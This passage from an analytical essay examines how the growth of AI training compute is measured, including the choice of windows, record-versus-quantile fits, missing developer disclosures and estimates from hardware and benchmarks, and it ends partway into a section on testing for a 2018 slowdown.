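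Total training compute grows more smoothly than the record because it depends less on any single release date. Kumar and Manning estimated that the year's largest model accounted for 46% of the training compute of all notable models in 2020 and 15% in 2022. Based on their figures, the share was about 37% in 2023. Combined with the compute of the largest models, these shares imply that the total grew about 5x per year from 2020 to 2022 and 7.5x in 2023. The largest model's compute grew about 3x per year from 2020 to 2022 and more than 18x in 2023.

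Fitting a line through all the records only partly solves the problem, because there are so few of them. Sevilla and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 2.3 to 19.3 months for the doubling time of the seven records from 2016 to 2022, including the AlphaGo outliers, or growth of 37x to 1.5x per year.

Hand-picked lists of famous models have a similar weakness. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line to twelve models, from AlexNet to estimated training runs in 2026, and gets growth of 3.5x per year. A line through only the first and last points would rise by more than 4x per year. The author calls the slope "fragile to point selection" and says that removing BERT-Large, an unusually small model for the list, would change it.

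In larger samples, it can matter less whether an estimate uses only the largest model at each date or the top 10. For models from outside China since late 2021, Epoch AI found growth of 4.2x per year using the largest model and 4.8x using the top 10. For Chinese models, the largest-model estimate was higher, at 3.1x per year compared with 2.9x for the top 10.

### Small models that join the list late

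A trend fitted to all notable models depends on small models as well as large ones, but small models tend to enter Epoch AI's database later. Epoch AI says the largest models usually qualify as notable at once, while a small one may not qualify until it has enough citations or users. Its staff also aim to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

The most recent year is therefore likely to be missing some small models, which makes its average too high. Suppose that half of all notable models are large and half are small, that the small ones use 100 times less compute, and that compute in both groups grows 4x per year. If only half of the small models from the latest year have been added to the database, the average of log compute for that year is 0.33 orders of magnitude too high, and compute appears to have grown 8.6x over the previous year instead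 of 4x.

This affects a fitted trend more when the series is short. The missing models would raise the estimate from 4x to about 4.2x in a series of ten yearly averages, but to 5.9x in a series of three. An apparent speed-up in the last two or three years of a notable-model series is therefore weak evidence of a real one until the small models have had time to be added.

Kumar and Manning ran into this problem. When they published their forecast in April 2025, the data for 2024 had noticeably few models at the low end of the compute range, so they left that year out and fitted their forecasting model to data from 2017 to 2023.

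Waiting doesn't remove every difference in coverage. Sevilla and colleagues considered what would happen if they added more models with few citations, which tend to use less compute. If the additions were spread evenly over time, the trend line would move down but keep its slope. But recent papers are easier to find than decades-old ones, so the additions would probably fall mostly in later years. That would lower the end of the series and make growth look slower.

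There is also an effect in the other direction. From 2016 to 2022, compute doubled every 10.7 months for the models that Sevilla and colleagues classed as large-scale and every 5.9 months for the rest, so a sample with more ordinary models would follow the faster trend more closely. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger. Epoch AI's estimate hardly changed when it more than tripled its sample of notable models, so in that case the effects were either small or largely cancelled out.

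### Fitting a high quantile instead

An analyst can follow a high quantile, such as the 90th percentile (the level that 90% of models fall below), instead of the largest model. In the first example above, the 90th percentile of the distribution is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean whether there are 10 models or 100, so it grows 4x per year, the same as the typical model.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used this approach to estimate what benchmark scores language models can reach with a given amount of training compute. They estimated the 98th percentile of scores instead of the best score. They did not study the growth of compute over time, but their reasons for using a percentile also apply to it.

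They object to the maximum mainly because it tends to rise with the number of models. A trend in the best scores would mix real improvement with changes in how many models people trained and how hard they searched for good settings. A single outlier can also determine the maximum. In their data, one small model scored 0.83 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 0.36. They suspected that such isolated results could come from overfitting to the benchmark or test questions leaking into the training data.

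A quantile line can also be tested against later data. If the line is right, about 98% of new models should fall below it. Zhang and colleagues fitted their curves to one period and checked them against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models below the curve was within two percentage points of the target. A line through the maximum values can't be tested this way, because there is no expected share of future models above it.

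The fit itself works like an ordinary regression with a different penalty. Least squares treats a point above the line the same as one an equal distance below it. Quantile regression uses the pinball loss:

loss = τ × r if the point is above the line, and (1 − τ) × r if it is below

Here r is the distance between the point and the line, and τ is the chosen quantile. For the 90th percentile, τ is 0.9, so a model one OOM above the line adds 0.9 to the total loss and a model one OOM below adds 0.1. The line with the smallest total loss has about 10% of the models above it.

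But fitting a line to a high percentile requires many models in each period. Zhang and colleagues could use the 98th percentile because they had scores for thousands of models. In 2023 there were 44 notable models with known compute, so on average fewer than one would lie above the 98th percentile and only four or five above the 90th. Even across all 333 models in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, which covers 14 years, only about seven would lie above a 98th-percentile line. A few unusual models could tilt that line, much as they can tilt a line through the records. The 80th or 90th percentile is more realistic for training compute.

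A quantile is also more sensitive than the maximum to the number of small models in the database. Suppose a year has 100 models and researchers add 100 more, all small. The largest model stays the same, but the 90th percentile moves from roughly the 10th-largest model to the 20th-largest. If the original models have the spread assumed earlier, this lowers the 90th percentile by about 0.66 OOM, or a factor of 4.6. If coverage of small models improves over the years, this effect would make growth look slower than it was.

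A quantile works best on a database whose coverage stays fairly constant, while the running top 10 is safer when researchers reliably find the large models but miss many small ones. Fitting both can help explain an apparent speed-up. If growth speeds up in the top 10 but not at the 90th percentile, the next thing to check is whether the number of models has increased.

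## Handling missing and uncertain compute figures

The companies that train the largest models publish very little about how they do it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 disclosures, 34 of them about the data, compute and other resources behind a flagship model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 out of 34. Some developers have also become less open. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute in 2024 (6.0 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025.

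According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times are no longer public for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Analysts need those numbers both to count operations and to estimate compute from hardware. The missing data mainly affects the most recent part of the trend. Epoch AI notes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

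### Estimating what developers don't disclose

Epoch AI worked around these gaps when it searched for models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies with enough hardware for such a run, including Google, OpenAI and xAI. To find models from lesser-known developers, it looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weakest model known to exceed the threshold. It also checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

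The current list has 33 models. Another 22 are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out that they exceed it. The list stops in mid-2025, so it leaves out Grok 4, the largest known training run.

| Precision of the estimate | Models | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | Parameter count and dataset size |
| Low | 14 | Benchmark scores, training cost or second-hand hardware reports |
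| Speculative | 10 | Comparison with similar models and the developer's resources |

Eight of the 33 models (24%), all from OpenAI or Google, have no compute figure, only a judgment that they exceeded the threshold. Four of the 11 models announced in 2025 lack a figure, compared with four of the 22 earlier ones. None of the 19 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has a high-precision estimate.

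When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its training data, analysts look for evidence of the hardware or the cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. It based the chip count partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it relied on comments from Anthropic that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". That cost could correspond to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

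Another approach is to infer compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models with known compute. When a model's compute is undisclosed, it finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median. Epoch AI tested the method by holding out models with known compute and estimating their compute from their scores. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The method put the largest Llama 3 model at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵, but it overestimated DeepSeek-V2 by a factor of more than four.

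Video generators have few benchmarks in common, so the evidence about their compute is weaker. Meta's Movie Gen used slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI placed OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 above that threshold, without giving a figure, because users preferred their output to Movie Gen's and both companies had large amounts of compute.

Some estimates also depend on other estimates. Inflection AI reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold. But Epoch AI listed the model at 1.0 × 10²⁵ because it outperformed Inflection-2, for which Inflection AI had reported that amount.

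Different methods can give very different compute estimates for the same model. For GPT-4.5, the estimate based on benchmark scores is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using the middle of the ranges for chip count and training time, about 63,000 chips running for 122 days, gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, about four times as much. Using the low end of both ranges and 30% utilisation gives 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still higher than the benchmark-based estimate.

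### How missing and late figures change the trend

If a record-setting model has no published or estimated compute figure, the largest-run series looks flatter than it should. Suppose the largest run grows 5x per year, but the record from the second year is missing. After two years, the true record is 25 times the starting level, but the highest known figure is only 5 times, so growth appears to be 2.2x per year. A running top 10 is less sensitive to one missing model, but it would also flatten if several leading developers stopped disclosing compute at once.

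A late estimate has the same effect as a missing one until it arrives. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in May and June 2024, but Epoch AI's database still had no compute figures for them in January 2025. A trend fitted then would have left out two leading models from the latest year, and adding them later could make growth in 2024 look faster. Small models added late have the opposite effect, so the direction of the error depends on which models are missing.

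When Epoch AI compared Chinese and other models, it used benchmark scores to estimate 11 missing compute figures, and the results barely changed. But that test covered models up to January 2025, before the period with the most limited data.

Estimates from benchmark scores tend to overstate compute growth, because they assume that a given score always requires the same amount of compute, and newer models tend to need less. If the compute needed for the same score fell by a factor of three each year and an analyst kept using an old curve relating scores to compute, true growth of 4x per year would look like 12x.

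Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It didn't use benchmark scores to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later model, because the result would probably have been too high. It also excluded reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute when they answer questions. Estimates can also be too low for a model that performs poorly for its size, which is one possible explanation for the low GPT-4.5 estimate.

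Compute figures inferred from benchmarks also can't be used to measure how much extra compute improves performance, because the inference already assumes a relationship between the two. Epoch AI advises leaving these figures out of such studies, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out.

### How much one wrong figure matters

The effect of an error in the last figure depends on the length of the series. Suppose compute grows 4x per year and an analyst calculates the rate from the first and last models only.

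| Length of series | Last figure half the true value | Last figure correct | Last figure twice the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.8x | 4x | 5.7x |
| 5 years | 3.5x | 4x | 4.6x |
| 10 years | 3.7x | 4x | 4.3x |

If growth is calculated from only the first and last models, a factor-of-two error in one compute figure changes the annual rate by a factor of 2 to the power 1/n over n years. That factor is 1.41 over two years but only 1.07 over ten. Fitting a line through more models reduces the effect in a long series. With one model a year for ten years (11 models), doubling the last figure raises the fitted rate from 4x to 4.1x a year. With three models over two years, doubling the last figure still raises the rate from 4x to 5.7x, because the middle model has no effect on the slope.

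Many compute estimates at the top of the ranking could be off by more than a factor of two. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a disagreement over whether xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a claim it calls dubious, or one closer to 10²⁶. Over two years, that tenfold difference would change the annual growth rate by a factor of 3.2. If the last estimate has Epoch AI's "Speculative" label and could be off by a factor of 30, a measured growth rate of 4x per year over the same two years could really be anywhere from 0.7x to 22x.

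### What a final training run leaves out

Even with perfect figures for every model, the series would cover only a small part of the compute used to develop AI. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that developers also pay for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models they never release.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread its research compute cost over several years, and the $1 billion was one year's share. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, which gives $2 billion for research and $5 billion for all research and development (R&D), including training.

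It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for OpenAI's releases from about April 2024 to March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. The total was about $500 million, or 10% of R&D compute spending. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that, since its final run would cost about $370 million using the middle of the hardware ranges and a price of $2 per chip-hour. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over four years instead of two, R&D spending would be $7 billion and the share for final runs about 7%. The reports also included projections for the last quarter of 2024, so none of these figures is exact.

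Denain and Wu found similar proportions at two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public. Final runs made up 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If OpenAI's other R&D work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would account for 10% of the spending but 18% of the FLOP.

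Sources differ on whether to count reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of general data (pre-training). Denain and Wu include post-training in the final run, while Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning separately if it was a distinct phase. Until recently this made little difference, because most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

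Leaving post-training out of compute estimates used to make little difference, but that has changed with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites one estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and a data series that left it out would then miss half of total training compute.

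Synthetic data raises a similar question. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10²⁶ FLOP and uses its output to train a smaller one with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the large model's training counts toward the smaller one, the smaller model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 11 times the compute of its own training run. Epoch AI raises whether to count it as an open question.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100x with each full generation of GPT. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

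Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had become a cheaper way to improve models. From about September 2024, new reasoning techniques let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and still $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data, and the factor varies between benchmarks.

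Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the experimental compute and enough good post-training data. Reinforcement learning takes longer on a larger model, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, so a delay would have hurt OpenAI. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI was unsure how much this mattered. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, after learning how to scale post-training further.

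OpenAI's total R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but an analyst who followed only the final training runs of its flagship models would have seen a decline.

The two series can move apart because:

compute in the final run = total R&D compute × share used for the final run

Suppose a developer's R&D compute grows from 100 units to 200 in one year and to 600 in the next. If its final training run takes 10% of the total in the first two years but only 3% in the third, the run grows from 10 units to 20 and then shrinks to 18, even as total R&D compute triples. A slowdown in final runs is therefore weak evidence that a developer is putting less compute into R&D.

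### Compute by developer

An alternative is to estimate the total computing capacity each developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five companies, with capacity measured in H100-equivalents (one equals the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip). The latest estimates are for the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
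| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The totals include inference, so they overstate research compute. Inference accounted for about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Applying those shares to its year-end capacity suggests that R&D compute grew about 3x in 2025, while total compute grew 4.5x. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's capacity goes to its AI lab rather than to cloud customers or systems that recommend content and ads.

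Whether OpenAI's compute growth sped up in 2025 depends on how its compute is estimated. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it used at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI converted to 103,000, 386,000 and 1,743,000 H100-equivalents. By this method, growth rose from 3.7x in 2024 to 4.5x in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives estimates based on reported cloud spending, which are 506,000 for the end of 2024 and 1.64 million for the end of 2025. With the same 2023 figure, growth would have fallen from 4.9x to 3.2x.

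Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly, whereas the spending method requires converting annual totals into a year-end level. Even with the power method alone, the 90% interval for the end of 2024 is 276,000 to 485,000, which is too wide to establish a speed-up.

The method for estimating Anthropic's compute changes partway through the series. The end-of-2024 estimate, 209,000 H100-equivalents, is based on cloud spending. The end-of-2025 estimate relies mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's data center capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Together, the estimates imply that compute grew 5.7x in a year, while Anthropic's reported cloud spending grew only 2.7x, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. Cheaper chips and a large increase in capacity late in 2025 could explain the difference, but so could an error in the memo.

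## Choosing the first and last year: AlexNet and the early estimates

Three analyses published between 2018 and 2022 put the doubling time of training compute at 3.4 months, more than two years, and 5.7 months. They used similar methods to estimate compute and counted many of the same models. Their results differed mainly because they used different windows, meaning the period between the first and last year of the series.

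### Three estimates in four years

The fastest rate came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the blog post that estimated AlexNet's compute in two ways. OpenAI picked 15 training runs from 2012 to 2017 that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, and the best-fitting line doubled every 3.4 months. (The original text gave 3.5 months, according to a copy kept by the research group AI Impacts.)

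OpenAI attributed most of this growth to researchers using more chips in parallel. From 2012 to 2014, most of the runs used one to eight graphics processors (GPUs). From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100, and by 2017 one project had run 800 GPUs for 28 days. The measured period therefore begins when researchers were using very little of the hardware they could have bought.

Three years later, Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to OpenAI's chart and concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. By Lyzhov's figures, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which came out 31 months earlier. At that rate, compute would take more than four years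 to double.

This apparent stall depends largely on the older, much higher estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute. On Epoch AI's current figures, the record in February 2019 was 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-3 used 36 times as much 15 months later. Readers commenting on Lyzhov's post also questioned its figure for AlphaStar, 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. One cited an earlier calculation of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have kept the largest runs roughly on OpenAI's trend. Another corrected Lyzhov's figure to 6 × 10²² FLOP.

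In *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) reached almost the opposite conclusion from Lyzhov, writing that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3". They compared GPT-3 with the fitted trendline, while Lyzhov compared it with AlphaGo Zero. The trendline predicted 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3's release date, 5.5 times what GPT-3 used, so the model was about eight months behind the trend.

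OpenAI's estimate puts AlphaGo Zero about 50 times above the same line extended back to October 2017, which makes any later model look small by comparison. But "uninterrupted" also overstates how steady the growth was. Lohn and Musser put the increase from AlexNet to GPT-3 at 600,000-fold, only one doubling more than OpenAI had found up to AlphaGo Zero. That averages to a doubling every 4.8 months over the whole period.

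### The same data with two end dates

Sevilla and colleagues found the 5.7-month doubling time in 93 models from AlexNet to February 2022. To find out why OpenAI's rate was much faster, they refitted the trend using only their own data from OpenAI's window, which ended in December 2017 with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. They also fitted separate lines to the large-scale models, the flagship projects selected by their z-score rule.

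| Window | All models | Large-scale models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 3.0 months (from September 2015) | 4.5 months |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months | 8.7 months | 4.2 months |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months | 10.7 months (from September 2015) | 5.7 months |

Sevilla and colleagues used 31 models for the period OpenAI studied, about twice as many as OpenAI, and got nearly the same doubling time. Adding four years of data cut their estimated growth rate from 9.5x to 4.3x per year. Most of the gap between the two analyses therefore comes from the end date, and little comes from the choice of models.

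The fast growth also disappears if the window ends earlier. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.3 months for the 20 models from 2010 to 2016. OpenAI's pace appears only in a window that includes 2016 and 2017 but no later years.

In the table, compute for all models doubled every 3.7 months before the split and every 4.5 months after it, but every 5.7 months over the whole period. If growth had simply slowed from one rate to the other, the overall doubling time would be about 4.0 months. The single line fitted to the whole period rises more slowly because the line for the earlier period ends at 10²¹ FLOP and the line for the later period starts 20 times lower, at 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

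An outlier near the split can produce this pattern. Suppose developers release one model a year for eleven years, and compute grows 4x per year except that the sixth model uses 100 times the trend value. A line fitted to the first six models rises 7.7x per year because the outlier raises its end, while a line fitted to the last six rises only 2.1x per year because the outlier raises its start. A line fitted to all eleven rises 4x per year, since an outlier in the middle raises the whole line without changing its slope. An analyst who split the series at the sixth model would therefore report a sharp slowdown even though the underlying growth rate stayed the same.

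Shorter windows also give less precise estimates. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, estimates that the training compute of notable models grew 4.4x per year between February 2022 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. The interval for the whole period since 2010 is much narrower.

### One trend that slowed, or two trends

Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations for why their estimate differed from OpenAI's. One is that training compute followed a single trend, doubling roughly every four months until the end of 2017 and every five months afterwards. If so, OpenAI correctly measured a fast period that was about to end.

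The other explanation is that flagship corporate projects began following a separate trend in late 2015. OpenAI's series starts with ordinary research models and ends with two of these flagship projects, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, so a line fitted to the whole series rises faster than the trend in ordinary models.

Sevilla and colleagues favored the two-trend explanation, arguing that it fitted developments after 2017 better because Lyzhov had found that the single trend did not continue. They also pointed to an abrupt change in funding. Outside estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, AlphaStar at $12 million and GPT-3 at $4.6 million, all far more than expected from earlier spending trends.

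The cost figures support a lasting new trend less strongly than they appear to, because they decline from 2017 to 2020. That decline fits a burst of spending by DeepMind at least as well.

The growth of ordinary models is better evidence for two trends. When Sevilla and colleagues split the data at 2016, before most of the flagship projects, they found that compute doubled every 5.3 months before the split and every 5.9 months for ordinary models after it. Both trend lines pass through about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at the split, so ordinary models show neither a jump nor a clear change of pace. But they chose by eye which models to call large-scale, and removing the highest points from a series tends to make the rest look smoother.

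They also claimed that separating the two groups could explain the whole gap with OpenAI without a longer window. By their central estimates, it explains about half. Removing the large-scale models from OpenAI's window lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 to 4.5 months, while extending the window lengthens it to 5.7. The 95% interval around the 4.5 months runs from 3.2 to 7.8, which is too wide to confirm or rule out their claim.

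### When deep learning began

Moving the start date makes much less difference. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.6 months (4.4x per year) for 98 models from 2010 on and 5.7 months (4.3x per year) for 91 models from 2012 on. The later start drops only seven models, and their compute lies close to the trend line for the rest.

AlexNet, the usual starting point for the deep learning era, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in September 2012. It was a large network, its developers trained it on GPUs, and it clearly beat older methods. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 because earlier systems had some or all of the same features:

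- **Size and depth.** Researchers had built networks at least as large as AlexNet in the 2000s. By 2010 some had up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.
- **GPUs.** Researchers described the benefits of GPUs for machine learning in 2005 and used them to train convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to, by 2006.
- **Results.** Neural networks had already beaten the previous best results in recognizing handwritten digits and traffic signs, and in a language task based on *Wall Street Journal* text.

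Speech recognition also moved to deep networks early. Participants at a 2009 workshop argued that the field would need them, and by 2012 four leading speech labs had published a similar shared view.

OpenAI described the use of GPUs in machine learning before 2012 as uncommon, while Sevilla and colleagues said that training large models on GPUs was already common by 2010. The examples Sevilla and colleagues give show that such training was possible and sometimes successful, but not that it was common. This disagreement has little effect on measurements of growth.

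The first year can matter much more in a short, hand-picked series. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of 18 quintillion calculations (1.8 × 10¹⁹) for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10²⁷) for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. These figures imply growth of about 9x per year. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020 instead gives less than 4x, because GPT-1, unlike GPT-3, was tiny next to the largest models of its time.

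### Starting in 1952

A series that starts in 2010 or 2012 covers only the fast period, so it can't show that growth was much slower before. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 21 months for 1952 to 2010, but that estimate is based on only 19 models and has a 95% interval of 16.2 to 31.3 months. Extending the early period through 2011 adds seven models and shortens the doubling time to 19.6 months.

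OpenAI found much the same when it extended its series back to the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1959. Compute doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. OpenAI suggested that the available computing power and researchers' willingness to pay for it had both limited growth.

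OpenAI aimed to estimate these older compute figures only to within a factor of ten. Over such a long window, a tenfold error in the 1959 figure would change the annual growth factor up to 2012 by about 4%, far too little to account for the change from 1.5x to 4.4x per year.

Fitting a single line to a long window can also hide the speed-up. From the start of the first fitted trend to the end of the second, compute rose from about 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 to 6 × 10²² in 2022, an average of 1.8x per year. That average overstates growth for most of the 70 years and greatly understates it for the last twelve.

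### Extending the trend to the size of the US economy

In 2018, OpenAI cautioned against being confident that the 3.4-month doubling would soon end. The largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI thought absolute limits were far away. But if chips don't get cheaper, growing from $5 million to $1 trillion at that rate takes fewer than 18 doublings, or only five years.

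In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, an early reply to OpenAI, Garfinkel drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same trend. If compute had been growing faster than people realized, each unit had contributed less to AI progress than they thought. The growth was also less sustainable, so progress might soon slow.

Lohn and Musser worked out when the trend would become unaffordable. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) and priced each at about $450, based on renting Google's AI chips and running them at full speed. They then let the cost grow with the trend:

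cost after t months = starting cost × 2^(t / 3.4)

On the trendline, a training run would cost just over $450 million at the end of 2021. The cost would pass $13.25 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson, in May 2023, and the gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States in June 2026.

Falling compute prices hardly delay that date. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every h months, the cost of the largest run doubles every 1 / (1/3.4 − 1/h) months. If h is 48, the cost's doubling time rises only from 3.4 to 3.7 months, and Lohn and Musser's crossing date moves to November 2026. If h is 24, the date moves to May 2027.

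An estimate based on chip supply gave a similar result. By December 2025, the trend would require running every GPU in every data center for three years on one model. Having ten times as many chips would delay that point by only a year.

Lohn and Musser used the calculation to argue that the trend had to break within two or three years, and perhaps had already broken.

### What happened instead

Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million. Lohn and Musser's trendline had reached that cost in early 2022 and was at about $2.5 trillion by July 2025. It passed US GDP in June 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that in July 2026 the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database had still cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

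Costs had been growing much more slowly than the trendline for years. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4x per year since 2016, compared with 11.5x on the trendline. The price of compute also fell faster than Lohn and Musser had assumed. If training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, it cost about $85 per petaFLOPS-day, less than a fifth of Lohn and Musser's price.

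The table below projects compute forward from GPT-3's level in May 2020, using the doubling time from each window. All the projections start from the same model, so they differ only because of the growth rate.

| Doubling time | Source and window | Projection for March 2023 | Projection for July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 2012–2017 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues, all models, 2012–2022 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
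| 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 24 months or more | Lyzhov, 2018–2020 | at most 8 × 10²³ | at most 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| | **Estimated compute of GPT-4 and Grok 4** | **2.1 × 10²⁵** | **5 × 10²⁶** |

The growth rate measured over the longest period was by far the most accurate. Projected forward, OpenAI's rate overestimated Grok 4's training compute by a factor of 170, and Lyzhov's underestimated it by a factor of more than 270. Both rates came from short periods that began or ended near AlphaGo Zero, then the largest known training run.

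The choice of starting model also helps explain why a projection with a 5.7-month doubling time comes close to Grok 4's compute. Projecting from AlexNet at the same rate gives only 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for July 2025, about an eighth of Grok 4's compute.

The result also counts against the explanation that Sevilla and colleagues preferred. If flagship models followed a separate, slower trend, the 9.9-month doubling time should have predicted Grok 4's compute best, but its prediction was too low by a factor of more than 20. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the apparent slowdown among large models might be noise, and had suggested the 2020 to 2022 chip shortage as one possible cause. The later data fit a temporary slowdown better than a permanently slower trend.

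It is still unclear in 2026 where the series should end. At the 5.7-month pace, compute would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2025, somewhat before GPT-6 Astra. But in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. A commenter replied that the largest Claude models may have used more. The series would show continued growth since Grok 4 if it ended with GPT-6 Astra, but a decline if it ended with a typical 2026 Claude model.

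## Testing for a change of pace: the 2018 break

To test whether growth changed partway through a series, an analyst can fit a line with a bend and check whether it follows the points much better than a straight line does. Epoch AI did this in 2024 and found that growth in the compute of the largest models slowed in about January 2018. When it applied the same test to all notable models, it found no reliable change, and the best-fitting bend was a speed-up.

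### Fitting a line that can bend

A kink adds one term to the formula for a straight line:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − T) + e

The new term is zero before the break date, T, and changes by d each year afterwards, so the slope is b before the break and b + d after it. For example, if b = 0.85 and d = −0.23, growth slows from 7.1x to 4.2x per year. A discontinuity adds one more term, a fixed amount added from T onwards, which makes the line jump at T.

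A computer tries each possible break date T and keeps the one that gives the best fit. It has to skip dates near either end of the series, because a line through only two or three models can have almost any slope. Epoch AI required at least ten models on each side of the break.

The extra terms always improve the fit, so Epoch AI used three checks on whether the improvement meant anything. One was the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which charges for each extra parameter. Apart from a constant, it is:

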